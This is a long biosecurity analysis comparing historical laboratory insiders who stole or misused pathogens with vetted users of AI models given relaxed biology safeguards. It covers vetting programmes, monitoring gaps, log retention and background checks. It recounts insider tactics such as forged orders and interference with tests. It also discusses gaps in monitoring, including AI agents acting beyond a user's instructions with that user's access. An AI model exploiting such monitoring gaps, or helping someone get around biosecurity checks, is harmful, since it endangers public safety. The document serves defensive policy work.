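The inquiry began in 2018, after officials learned that a Chinese patent named Qiu as an inventor. Canada's intelligence service concluded that she had hidden close ties with Chinese institutions, including an application to a state recruitment programme, and had misled investigators about them. Cheng had broken security rules, including those on supervising visitors. Qiu denied deliberate wrongdoing. Neither had faced criminal charges when the files came out, and no court has tested the findings, which come from the intelligence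 service and their employer.

Qiu arranged a shipment of Ebola and Nipah viruses that went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in March 2019. The shipment drew much public attention, but it was not a theft, because the laboratory had approved it. The case against Qiu depended mostly on knowledge she had allegedly shared and interests she had not declared, and a stock check would not have revealed either. Her case is the hardest of these to classify, because international collaboration was part of her job and the alleged offence was largely that she concealed its extent.

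### Orders that looked legitimate

Theft was less common in Carus's catalogue than asking. In 11 of the 33 acquisitions, the perpetrators got their agent from a legitimate supplier.

Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria in 1995 from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to researchers. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The supplier sent the vials but grew suspicious when he called to complain about the delay, and the authorities recovered them. Harris said he was working on medical treatments for plague, and Carus notes that investigators found no evidence of a worse purpose. Possessing the bacteria was legal then, so prosecutors relied on the false statements in his order. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and received probation. Congress responded to the case with the first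 controls on transfers of such agents.

Harris gave his real name but lied about where he worked, so he was closer to an impostor than an insider. A telephone call to his supposed laboratory might have exposed him. His reputation also lasted longer than the evidence justified. In 1998 the FBI arrested him again, mistakenly believing that he possessed a biological weapon.

A similar check would not have stopped the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon that contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella in 1984 and made about 751 people ill. They ran a state-licensed medical laboratory, and their medical corporation bought the bacteria from an ordinary supplier. Licensed laboratories used that strain for quality control, so the laboratory had a real need for it, but the people running the laboratory were planning to keep local residents from voting.

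Some suppliers did resist. In 1932 a doctor in India began trying to get plague bacteria from the Haffkine Institute in Bombay, the only place in the country that kept them, for a man who wanted to kill his half-brother. The institute's caution delayed the murder, but the doctor got a usable culture after more than a year and five failures, and the half-brother was killed.

### How the cases came to light

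| Case | Apparent motive | What exposed it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki, 1964–66 | Grievance, disputed | Anonymous tip, after the hospital had kept quiet | Convicted on appeal |
| Kranz, 1970 | Quarrel over rent | Doctors found an unusual parasite | Charged; no verdict in Carus |
| Stewart, 1992 | Child support | Diagnosis four years later | Convicted |
| Harris, 1995 | Unclear | Supplier's suspicion | Convicted of fraud |
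| Thompson, 1995–96 | Broken relationship; unclear for colleagues | Outbreak matched to laboratory stock | Convicted |
| Butler, 2003 | No intent to harm shown | His own report of missing vials | Convicted on shipping and financial charges |
| Qiu and Cheng, 2018–19 | Foreign ties | A patent | Dismissed; no charges by February 2024 |
| Fort Detrick, 2025 | Lovers' quarrel, reported | Not clear from public accounts | Alleged |

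Illness exposed most of the deliberate infections. This is a poor way to find an insider because somebody has already been harmed, and it works only if doctors recognise that the illness is unusual. Thompson's choice of a rare strain made the laboratory an obvious suspect, but typhoid was common enough in Japan that the judges at Suzuki's trial doubted he had infected anyone. Another Japanese doctor, Tei-Sabro Takahashi, also counted on typhoid being common when he gave contaminated food to the families and staff of rival physicians in the 1930s. One of the rivals worked out what his sick relatives had eaten and had the leftovers tested.

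Thompson and Suzuki could also interfere with the tests that might have exposed them. Thompson swapped a sample, and Suzuki told a laboratory assistant that there was no need to test one patient for typhoid because doctors had already settled the diagnosis. Suzuki denied this in court, but the judges believed the assistant. A hospital that relies on its own laboratory to explain an outbreak can be misled if the culprit works there.

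Stock records did little to catch anyone. Thompson's employer seems to have noticed that stock was missing only after people fell ill, and Butler reported the missing vials himself. Colleagues and acquaintances were a better source, though an unreliable one. Suzuki's hospital had the information and suppressed it. Richey suspected Thompson a year before the pastry attack, but Carus does not say whether he told anyone at the hospital, or when her co-workers heard her admission. It would therefore be unfair to assume that they stayed silent while there was still time to prevent the second attack.

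### What the record leaves out

Carus excluded health workers who poison patients with biological substances that have ordinary medical uses, such as Arnfinn Nesset, a Norwegian nursing home manager convicted in 1983 of murdering 22 residents. Carus reasoned that such people already have access to both the poison and the victims, so their cases reveal little about what a terrorist could do. He also thought there were enough of them to distort his figures. The exclusion makes sense in a study of terrorism, but it removes some of the cases most relevant to a study of insiders.

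His sources skew the rest of the catalogue. He worked mainly from English-language material, much of it American newspapers he could search electronically, and 147 of his 180 confirmed cases were in North America. Most were anthrax hoaxes, which he accepted on a single report, while he required an authoritative source or two independent ones for other cases. The catalogue has 153 cases from the 1990s and only nine from the 1980s. Some of that rise was probably real, but recent events were also easier to find.

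Other crimes may never have come to light. Oregon officials at first blamed the salmonella outbreak on unhygienic restaurant workers, and the truth emerged only a year later, after the group collapsed. An insider who secretly infects a few people with a common disease could easily go unnoticed. Institutions may also deal with misconduct privately, as Suzuki's hospital tried to do. The cases after 2000 are an even less systematic sample, since they are known largely because they became news.

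Nobody can work out from the catalogue how likely a laboratory worker is to become an insider, because it lacks a base rate, the share of people with access who intend harm. Carus counted perpetrators without knowing how many others had the same access and never misused it. The cases also can't show how well controls work, because a person who was refused access or decided against a theft leaves no crime to record. Carus warned that a few more cases could noticeably change his results.

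Trained people have stolen pathogens from places where they were trusted and used the pathogens against colleagues, housemates and patients. Their known motives were mostly personal, so a check designed to find terrorists would probably have missed them. Training also seems to help people obtain an agent. Of the 36 cases where the perpetrators apparently had no scientific or medical training, only six involved someone who obtained one. But Carus could not establish the perpetrators' expertise in 121 of his 180 cases, so this comparison is rough.

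## How AI developers approve and supervise trusted biology users

A supplier could have confirmed that the Rajneeshees' medical laboratory had a state licence, but could not have known what the people running it were planning. AI developers have a similar problem when they approve a company or university to use a bio-capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic run the two best-documented trusted access programmes, and both mainly vet organisations. At OpenAI, the approved organisation chooses which of its staff get access, so OpenAI may know little about the people who use the model.

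### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI has widened its biology programme quickly. GPT-Rosalind's first customers in April 2026 included the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. In May, OpenAI extended access to selected US and allied government partners and began sponsoring outside developers of biodefence tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine coalition CEPI among the partners. In September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

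Organisations that only want help from OpenAI's general-purpose "mainline" models can apply for a separate access tier. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to have a verifiable identity, belong to the organisation and have authority to apply on its behalf. The research purpose must also fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before approving the application and at any time afterwards.

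The long list of acceptable purposes includes vaccine development and public health work, but also regulatory compliance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which would presumably cover an investor assessing a biotechnology company. Trusted users may therefore include people who have never worked in a laboratory. Each customer may use the programme only for the activities in its approved application, and must tell OpenAI if the information it gave changes materially. Giving a false answer or failing to report such a change is a material breach of contract.

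For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI also considers how well the applicant organization is run. In a mid-2026 version of its form, *Request access*, the company asked for research with a clear public benefit, processes for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk, and one person accountable for safety. After submitting the form, the applicant had to pass a government ID check and supply basic business information. OpenAI also runs business verification and compliance screening on non-government applicants, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

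OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page current in November 2026, describes how organisations get access. OpenAI reviews each application and decides which of two tiers the organisation qualifies for. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the older 5.5 model. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of organisations. Discovery customers need another review to move up to Research. After OpenAI approves an application, a verified owner or administrator at the organisation must accept the terms and authorise activation.

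The organisation then decides which of its members can use the model. OpenAI tells administrators of enterprise accounts to keep the model switched off for ordinary members and to switch it on for a group of approved users. It also warns them that a person with more than one role can still get a permission through one role when it is switched off in another. Someone who got access through that mistake would not strictly be an insider, since nobody knowingly gave it to them, but OpenAI might not be able to distinguish them from an approved user.

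Laboratories at US universities have had a separate route to GPT-Rosalind since 15 October, when OpenAI announced sponsored access in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The scientist who heads the laboratory (the principal investigator) or a designated lead applies for access and then manages it. Approval for one laboratory does not extend to others at the same university. This keeps decisions about access close to people who know the students and staff, though a laboratory head is unlikely to have training in insider risk. Enterprise customers' security and privacy arrangements do not automatically apply to the academic plan.

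### What customers promise about insiders

OpenAI's contract for the mainline tier explicitly covers insider risk. The customer ticks a declaration that it has misconduct policies and channels for reporting concerns, such as anonymous reporting. It also declares that it has "baseline insider risk controls". OpenAI's examples are periodic access reviews, separation of duties for people in privileged roles, and background checks "where appropriate". An access review checks whether each person still needs their access. Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive job so that, for example, the administrator who creates accounts is not the only person checking how colleagues use them.

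The customer must also name someone to lead its response to insider threats and actively oversee access to the programme. This is sensible, since the Army may have left Ivins's waivers unused because nobody had the specific job of using them. The reporting channels address another failure in that case, the silence of his colleagues.

OpenAI's terms leave the customer to decide how often to review access, what a background check should cover and when one is appropriate. The person signing certifies that the answers are accurate "after due inquiry". OpenAI may ask for evidence, but the terms do not require the customer to submit any with the declaration. An organisation can make the declaration in good faith and still have controls that work badly. The institute that employed Ivins, for example, could truthfully have declared that its staff went through background investigations.

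A customer that suspects misuse, unauthorised access or a breach of the terms must notify OpenAI within 24 hours, even if its own inquiry is unfinished. OpenAI can then demand more assurances, add conditions, or suspend or end access without a refund. If someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must also cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims, unless the customer is a government body that the law bars from agreeing to this. These penalties give customers a reason to prevent misuse but also a reason not to report it, and it is uncertain whether OpenAI could enforce the terms against a customer that doesn't report.

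GPT-Rosalind customers have similar duties. They must limit the model to authorised people with a legitimate need, give each person no more access than the work requires, and remove access when the need ends.

### The safeguards OpenAI lifts and keeps

Unlike the mainline GPT-5.5, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI also chose not to run automated monitors that block potentially unsafe answers in real time. It described its system of trusted access and responsible deployment as the "primary safeguard".

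OpenAI still trains the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and the model has the same limits on harmful cyber activity as GPT-5.5. After granting access, OpenAI also looks for misuse using automated classifiers, signals from the account or organisation, information from customers and, where available, specialist review. It can narrow or revoke access in response.

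This arrangement depends heavily on the initial approval. If an approved scientist asks for something dangerous and the model does not recognise the request as malicious, the scientist gets the answer before anyone reviews it. SecureBio's results for an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, a different OpenAI model, give reason for caution about relying on a model's own judgement. OpenAI published a separate account of GPT-Rosalind-6 and its safeguards in October 2026, so the June system card's details apply only to the older model.

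Unexpectedly, OpenAI monitors customers in Rosalind's Discovery tier, who get the weaker model, more strictly than those in its Research tier. Pathogen laboratories did the opposite and added personnel rules for the most dangerous agents. OpenAI may reason that Research customers have passed a tougher review and that their ordinary work would constantly set off alarms. But if the wrong person passes that review, there is less monitoring to catch the mistake.

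The mainline tier is harder for outsiders to judge because OpenAI does not specify on the application page which restrictions it relaxes. When it described an earlier scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI referred to a "less restricted version" of its services and acknowledged that the standard safeguards could cause researchers considerable friction. It does not appear to have published how many organisations it has approved or rejected, or how often a specialist reviews their activity.

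### Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic began with broader restrictions for the public and a smaller trusted group. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it redirected certain sensitive requests to an older, less capable model. HLTH (2026) reported that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, Fable's less restricted counterpart, only to members of its cybersecurity partnership, Project Glasswing, and to selected biology researchers. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explained that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable's general release by weeks or months.

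Biologists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic calls the applicants researchers but the approved customers "vetted organizations". It does not say there whether it checks every user or leaves this to the employer.

Scores on a benchmark of scientific research tasks give a rough idea of how much the public safeguards hinder users. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Most scientists would hardly notice a difference that small, but the benchmark is not specific to biology. A virologist, whose work is much closer to the restricted subjects, would probably lose far more by using Fable.

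Anthropic still monitors trusted users of Mythos for safety, and by default it keeps their data for 30 days to do so. It is developing automated monitoring of prompts and answers stored in customers' own systems, for organisations that do not want Anthropic to hold their data. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers who were already exempt from data retention can keep their exemption. Anthropic does not mention the same exception for biologists.

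Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about what it expects of these organisations. Its product page has no approval criteria, no list of insider controls and no deadline for reporting misuse, though its contracts may cover all three. The page also does not list the biology safeguards that Anthropic lifts for an approved organisation.

Governments can also affect who counts as a trusted user. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a period earlier in 2026, and Anthropic restored access for some US organisations after the US government approved it.

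### Google and the makers of specialist tools

Google does not appear to have published a similar scheme for relaxing the biological safeguards on its Gemini models. Its best-documented access arrangement is for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version that Google hosts. People who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can also download the model's weights, the numerical values set in training. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through a hosted service and has released a smaller version openly for academic research.

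Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that companies restrict such tools for commercial as well as security reasons. The rules for AlphaFold 3 separate academics from businesses rather than safe users from dangerous ones. Microsoft had a more direct security purpose when it worked with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, to set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA order screening. Some of this material could help a customer get around the screening.

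### NTI's framework

In a framework written for NTI, Carter and Butchello propose that checks on users of a biological AI tool should depend on how dangerous the tool is and on whether users get a copy of it or only access to a hosted version. The framework covers tools trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, rather than general chatbots. Carter and Butchello wrote it after interviewing people who build, fund and study these tools, and revised it after a workshop in September 2025.

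| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

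Giving users the full model calls for stricter checks than giving them access to a hosted version, because the developer loses control of the model. A skilled user can remove the built-in safeguards and share copies that the developer cannot get back. With a hosted version, the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and end a user's access.

A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules would be level 1. One trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do, would be level 4. Carter and Butchello would also consider a higher level for tools that produce designs unlike anything in nature or that work across many kinds of organism. They say nobody has established the best way to assign the levels, and offer their method as a starting point for developers who lack the resources for a full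 risk assessment.

The framework also suggests ways to check users. To confirm that a user is legitimate, a developer could verify an institutional email address and affiliation. If the user must have a reason for access, the developer could add a video call or a government ID check, and look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, it could examine grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often go further with high-risk orders by asking for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

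Such checks can exclude legitimate users. Several interviewees worried that measures of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One wanted a person to decide instead of an automated system. OpenAI's requirements for GPT-Rosalind raise the same concern, because a small laboratory may do excellent work without enterprise-grade security or someone to run an insider-risk programme.

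Because OpenAI and Anthropic host their own models, even a level 4 rating would require only that the user be legitimate and have a reason for access. OpenAI is stricter in some respects, since it asks about the intended research and, for GPT-Rosalind, how the organisation is governed. But the NTI checks are meant for each user, while OpenAI's published ID check covers the person who submits the form. Contacting a colleague might have exposed an impostor such as Harris, but it would have been much less useful against Suzuki, whose hospital post was real.

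### The "Know Your Scientist" proposal

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose making research institutions formally responsible for the people they vouch for. They argue that current methods cannot reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so developers should put more effort into deciding whom to trust. They base their proposal on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify identities and watch for suspicious transactions. It has three tiers of control, all of which would apply to every user.

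Under institutional gatekeeping, a researcher applies for access through their university, company or institute, which confirms who they are and vouches for the proposed work. The developer decides which institutions to trust, and expects more of them when the model is more dangerous. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research or a good compliance record. It would also reject anyone on certain government exclusion lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws. Independent scientists could still get access if an institution agreed to sponsor and supervise them.

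Output screening would then compare the model's designs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A match would prompt questions, and the developer could withhold the result during the review. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a vaccine researcher whose designs resemble influenza proteins. A reviewer would see that this fits the researcher's declared purpose and let the work continue, but would look more closely at the same result from someone who had said they were analysing mitochondrial genomes.

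The last tier is behavioural monitoring, which looks for patterns over a longer period, such as repeated flagged results or use that does not match the stated research. A person would have to review the evidence before the developer suspended anyone. Developers would share a list of users who had lost access for misuse, so that those users could not move to a competitor. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who caused problems could lose access for all its researchers.

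The proposal would fill a gap in OpenAI's arrangements by making an institution answer to the developer for each researcher by name. Holding back suspicious results would also be a stronger safeguard than reviewing them after the user has them. However, Feldman and colleagues designed the screening for biological sequences. Much of the help scientists get from a general model is ordinary advice, and a developer cannot compare a paragraph about an experiment with a database of pathogens the way it can a sequence.

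Relying on institutions is harder to defend. Feldman and colleagues expect the threat of losing access to make institutions vet people carefully, but it could also lead them to hide misconduct, as Suzuki's hospital did. The shared list would make a ban much more effective, but a false positive could shut an innocent scientist out of every major tool at once. Human review reduces that risk, and a right of appeal to someone outside the company that imposed the ban would reduce it further.

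### Software agents with a trusted user's access

All these schemes are built around an identifiable person or organisation, but a growing share of the work goes through software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on someone's behalf. OpenAI's customers can use GPT-6 Rosalind Research in Work, in the coding agent Codex or, with separate approval, through a connection to their own software, but not in the ordinary chat window. In Codex, a scientist can give the model a large dataset and a question, and the model helps choose an analysis and runs the steps. The scientist may never see many of the intermediate requests.

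OpenAI's rules mainly restrict access by outsiders. Customers may not share credentials or give people outside the organisation access to the model through an agent or other service. Under the mainline contract, the customer is liable for any use of its credentials that breaches the terms, apparently whether a person or an agent made the request. This liability does not settle whose intentions the developer should assess when an agent makes the request.

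A few of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that hosting a tool and running basic checks on users could help keep bots out. These measures may stop a bot that has no account, but they help little when an approved scientist logs in and hands the task to an agent, because the agent then has the scientist's access.

When an AI agent sends the requests, it makes sense to treat the person who set its task as the user. If that person told the agent to do something harmful, they are an insider in the usual sense, and the agent is their tool. This approach works less well when the agent goes beyond its instructions, because the person responsible may have had no harmful intention for vetting to find. It also fails when a company's internal tool sends many employees' questions through one account, because the developer's records might then identify the company but not the employee.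 Developers could require each request from an agent to name the approved person who started the task, but OpenAI's published terms do not include such a rule.

### Reported misuse by approved users

As of early December 2026, there are no public reports of an approved user misusing any of these biology programmes, but this is only weak evidence that the vetting works. GPT-Rosalind has been available for less than eight months, and academic laboratories have been able to apply for access for less than two months. A customer that discovers misuse has to tell OpenAI, but the published terms do not require either to tell the public. Most of the known laboratory poisoners were discovered because people fell ill, but a scientist who misused a model to plan something harmful might leave no visible sign for a long time.

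## How far a model user resembles a laboratory insider

With no known misuse by approved users to learn from, the argument for placing insider controls on them depends mainly on an analogy with laboratories. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pathogen workers and trusted users both have access that someone could use to cause grave harm.
2. Both groups have passed some form of vetting.
3. People who have passed vetting sometimes cause harm anyway.
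4. Controls that reduce this risk in laboratories should therefore reduce it among trusted users.

### Testing the premises

Unlike a released pathogen, a model's answer is harmless until somebody acts on it, so whether the two kinds of access are comparable depends on how much the model's help adds. OpenAI got mixed results when it tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and described how a realistic mistake could make each one fail. The model answered about 53% of the test's questions correctly, nine percentage points more than the mainline GPT-5.5. In another test, the model had to identify which of five similar protein designs would bind to its target. It succeeded on about 3% of problems with four attempts at each, far below the 50% that OpenAI had proposed as the level for concern.

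These results date from June 2026, and newer models are stronger, but one result still matters for trusted access. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on virology troubleshooting because OpenAI had not trained it specifically in virology. For virology work, an approved user therefore mostly gains a model that refuses fewer requests, which can add to the risk even if the model has no more knowledge of virology than the public one.

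It is only loosely true that laboratory insiders and trusted model users have both been vetted. The FBI check covers every person with access to a select agent. Anthropic describes the users of Mythos 5.1 as vetted individuals and organisations, but OpenAI leaves the choice of individual users to its customers, so some trusted users may have had no check beyond their employer's. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, notes that neighbouring fields already verify users through their institutions, but that nobody has done so systematically for AI biosecurity.

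A developer's own staff resemble laboratory workers more closely than its customers do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) uses "insider threats" to mean employees and contractors who might misuse, steal or tamper with a company's internal models. Like Ivins, they work for the institution that holds the dangerous item and may be able to take it. Even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. A trusted customer is more like an outside laboratory that receives samples, since the supplier approves the recipient but doesn't supervise the work.

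The premise that vetted people sometimes cause harm carries over most easily, because it concerns people rather than what they can access. Many trusted users are laboratory scientists, with the same quarrels, debts and grievances as their colleagues. It is much less clear how often such people cause harm. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, judged from history that the insider risk was uncertain but probably quite small. Its report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), came out nine months after the FBI publicly accused Ivins, so the board had taken his case into account.

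Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not necessarily follow, because a control may depend on some feature of laboratories that model users lack. The board had faced a similar problem when advising on whether pathogen laboratories should adopt a national personnel reliability programme, the formal system of vetting, medical review, testing and continuing observation used in nuclear and chemical weapons work.

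The board advised against adopting the weapons model, partly because pathogens differ from weapons materials. Most select agents occur in nature, so guarding laboratories cannot close off every source, and a person can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. Weapons research had also been "born classified", and its staff expected strict security, while nearly all select agent research was unclassified and much of it took place in universities used to sharing materials. The board preferred a stronger FBI check and a greater sense of responsibility among researchers. The government later adopted part of the weapons model anyway, when it required suitability assessments for people with access to Tier 1 agents, which suggests that controls should be borrowed one at a time.

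### Material and information

A pathogen worker may have everything needed to do harm in one building. Ivins controlled the flask, worked in a laboratory equipped for anthrax, had spent two decades making spores or supervising others who made them, and had published more than 50 papers on the subject. A dishonest model user gets information, such as explanations, analyses, designs and plans. Unless they also work in a suitable laboratory, they still need a biological agent, equipment and practical skill, and each of these gives somebody else a chance to stop them. A DNA supplier might refuse an order, or a colleague might ask what an experiment is for.

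OpenAI's troubleshooting test suggests that models can supply some of the knowledge that scientists usually learn through lab work. But finding a mistake in a written procedure is easier than noticing it while doing the work, and the model cannot practise the technique for the user.

The gap between having information and having material may be narrowing. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are making available capabilities that only state programmes once had. Automation matters most for this comparison, because a user who can send instructions to a robotic laboratory needs less equipment and skill of their own. GovAI has called for physical containment standards for such "self-driving" laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review. Such standards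 would apply even if the user had already obtained help from the model.

### People with access to both

Developers are likely to approve many model users who also work with pathogens, although the comparison so far treats the two groups as separate. Their programmes favour established institutions with real research projects, and some of those institutions work with dangerous pathogens. A scientist at one of these institutions might have lawful access to a pathogen, a laboratory and a model with relaxed safeguards.

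How much the model adds to the danger depends on what the scientist already knows. A model would probably have taught Ivins little about anthrax. It could make more difference to someone whose access exceeds their skill, such as a junior researcher or a specialist moving into an unfamiliar field. The laboratory may have unintentionally relied on that lack of skill as a safeguard.

*BioTIER* recommends keeping restrictions on content about high-consequence select agents even for verified researchers. The model would then give the least help with the agents that are most dangerous for a person to have. This would hinder the legitimate specialists who have the best reason to ask, including people developing vaccines against those agents. A developer could instead relax the restrictions for a named project after hearing from the laboratory that supervises it, though this would take longer and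 depend on the laboratory's judgement.

The laboratory also knows which agents a scientist may handle, while the developer may know what the scientist asks a model. Each organisation's records might look ordinary alone, and neither would notice a worrying combination unless they shared information. The laboratory could at least consider a scientist's access to bio-capable models when it reviews their access to a select agent.

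### Counting pathogens

Inventory control means keeping a record of dangerous material and checking the stock against it. The method suits nuclear material and toxins, which don't multiply, because a thief who takes some leaves less behind. US laboratories must record how much toxin remains in each vial after every use, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*. But someone can take a trace of a living microbe from a vial, put the vial back and grow more elsewhere, and nothing will be missing at the next count.

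The log for Ivins's flask had more basic faults. In 1997 he combined spores from another Army facility with some from his own laboratory, about a litre in all. He recorded transfers by date, recipient and quantity, but left some out and made an arithmetic error of 100 ml. Investigators later checked each entry against laboratory notebooks and interviewed the researchers who had received material. According to the Department of Justice, they found 14 unrecorded withdrawals from before the letters. They also found that the log did not account for about 220 ml, roughly a fifth of the original stock.

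His technicians were also confused. Both kept making new spores, one because she thought the original supply had run out and the other because she thought she was adding to it. But nobody added anything to the flask after 1997, and investigators never learned what happened to the new spores.

The missing 220 ml is better evidence of poor record-keeping than of theft. The withdrawals included Ivins's own use and transfers to other researchers, all of whom the FBI investigated. Even a perfect log would not have shown the loss of the few drops the sender needed. The paperwork was more useful after the attack. Eight of the 1,070 samples in the FBI's collection matched the letters, and investigators used submission records to trace all eight to the flask.

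In January 2009, a spot check at the same institute found 20 samples of a dangerous virus in a box listed as holding 16. The commander ordered a search of all 335 freezers and refrigerators, which lasted from early February to late May. The Army suspended most select agent work there during its security review, according to CIDRAP's *Army lab inventoried, suspected plague in Libya, food safety bill advances* (2009). Staff found more than 9,200 unrecorded vials, some containing the agents of anthrax, Ebola and plague. Researchers who retired or moved on had left most of the vials in freezers, and the institute destroyed about half.

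Officials also reported that nothing was missing from about 70,000 items catalogued since 2005, according to CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab*. But the count could not establish that nobody had stolen anything. The institute did not know it had the unlisted vials, so a thief could have taken any of them before the search without creating a shortfall. Someone could also have taken a trace from a listed vial and left the vial in place. The count was still useful because it corrected the records and removed material nobody needed.

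The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) recommended that the government stop requiring laboratories to count vials of living agents, except when moving them between sites. Its committee thought that counting created a "false sense of security". It recommended that laboratories instead record which agents they have, where they keep them, who has access to them and when, and what they intend to use them for.

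Regulators have accepted only part of this. Under the current guidance, laboratories must account for vials in long-term storage but need not keep the same inventory records for working stock, meaning material in an ongoing experiment or frequent use. If a laboratory groups 14 stored vials of infected mouse tissue under one reference number, for example, its record must show all 14. Everyone with access to either kind of stock must have passed the FBI check, so the rules rely more on controlling people when it comes to working stock, which is counted less strictly.

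### Copies and logs

Model outputs are even harder to count than microbes, because a user can copy an answer any number of times. The developer also cannot recall an answer. However, a request to a hosted model can leave a much better record than a visit to a laboratory freezer.

| What someone takes | Does the original stock shrink? | Can they make more? | What a record could show |
|---|---|---|---|
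| Toxin | Yes | Not from the toxin alone | The quantity left after each use |
| Living pathogen | Not noticeably, if they take a trace | Yes, by growing it | Who entered the room and which vials remain |
| Model answer | No | Yes, by copying it | The full request and answer |
| Copy of the model itself | No | Yes, by copying it | The download, but not later use |

A stolen copy of a model is the closest match to a stolen culture, because the thief can keep using it while the original stays in place. Users of hosted models never receive a copy, so this danger comes mainly from AI companies' staff and from hackers.

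The National Research Council's advice suits hosted models better than it suited pathogens. A developer can record which model someone used, when, through which account and for what declared purpose, and can keep an exact copy of what the person received. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a similar approach for hazardous biological data used to train AI. Approved researchers would work with the data inside "trusted research environments", which are secure systems with strict identity checks and continuous monitoring, under agreements that limit them to public-interest projects.

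A log is useful only if it identifies the right person and still exists when someone needs it. Under the rules in force in 2009, US laboratories had to keep their select agent inventory records for three years, and the anthrax investigators relied on notebooks older than that. Anthropic keeps exchanges for 30 days by default, so investigators who started six months after a suspicious request might find no record of it, unless the company had kept the exchange for another reason. Even a complete log cannot show what the user did with the answer.

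### Three questions for any borrowed control

A control can work well in a laboratory but be useless for models, or suit models well but be unproven. Three questions help to tell these cases apart, and inventory control serves as an example of how to apply them.

- **Which route to harm does it block?** Counting can reveal that a whole vial has gone, or that toxin is running short. It does not block the theft of a trace of a living agent, which is the route an expert insider would be more likely to choose.
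- **What evidence shows that it works?** The 2009 search shows that a determined count can find thousands of errors. It did not catch a thief, and it cannot reveal whether the prospect of a count had deterred one.
- **Does the condition it relies on exist for model users?** Inventory control needs something that runs short when a person takes it. A model's answers never do, so a developer has to control who can ask and examine what they receive.

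## Background checks and identity checks

The FBI's Security Risk Assessment is meant to keep select agents away from people "who might intend to misuse them", according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. Databases don't record intentions, so the FBI searches them for facts such as convictions, which are a poor guide to what a person plans to do.

### Three laws and a list of disqualifying facts

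The check grew out of three laws. In 1996, after Harris's plague order, Congress required the health department to regulate transfers of dangerous agents between laboratories, as the National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015) recounts. Those rules largely did not cover a laboratory that already held an agent and never shipped it. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for a "restricted person" to possess, ship or receive a select agent.

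The Bioterrorism Response Act of 2002 then extended registration to laboratories that possess or use the agents and required a check on each person with access. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins*, the Attorney General searches government databases for the "sole purpose" of finding people in the categories Congress listed.

The list of restricted persons is in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It covers anyone who:

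- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or has ever been convicted of one;
- is a fugitive from justice or an unlawful user of controlled drugs;
- is in the United States unlawfully;
- is a national of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident, or acts for such a country;
- "has been adjudicated as a mental defective" or committed to a mental institution;
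- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces;
- belongs to a terrorist organisation or acts for one.

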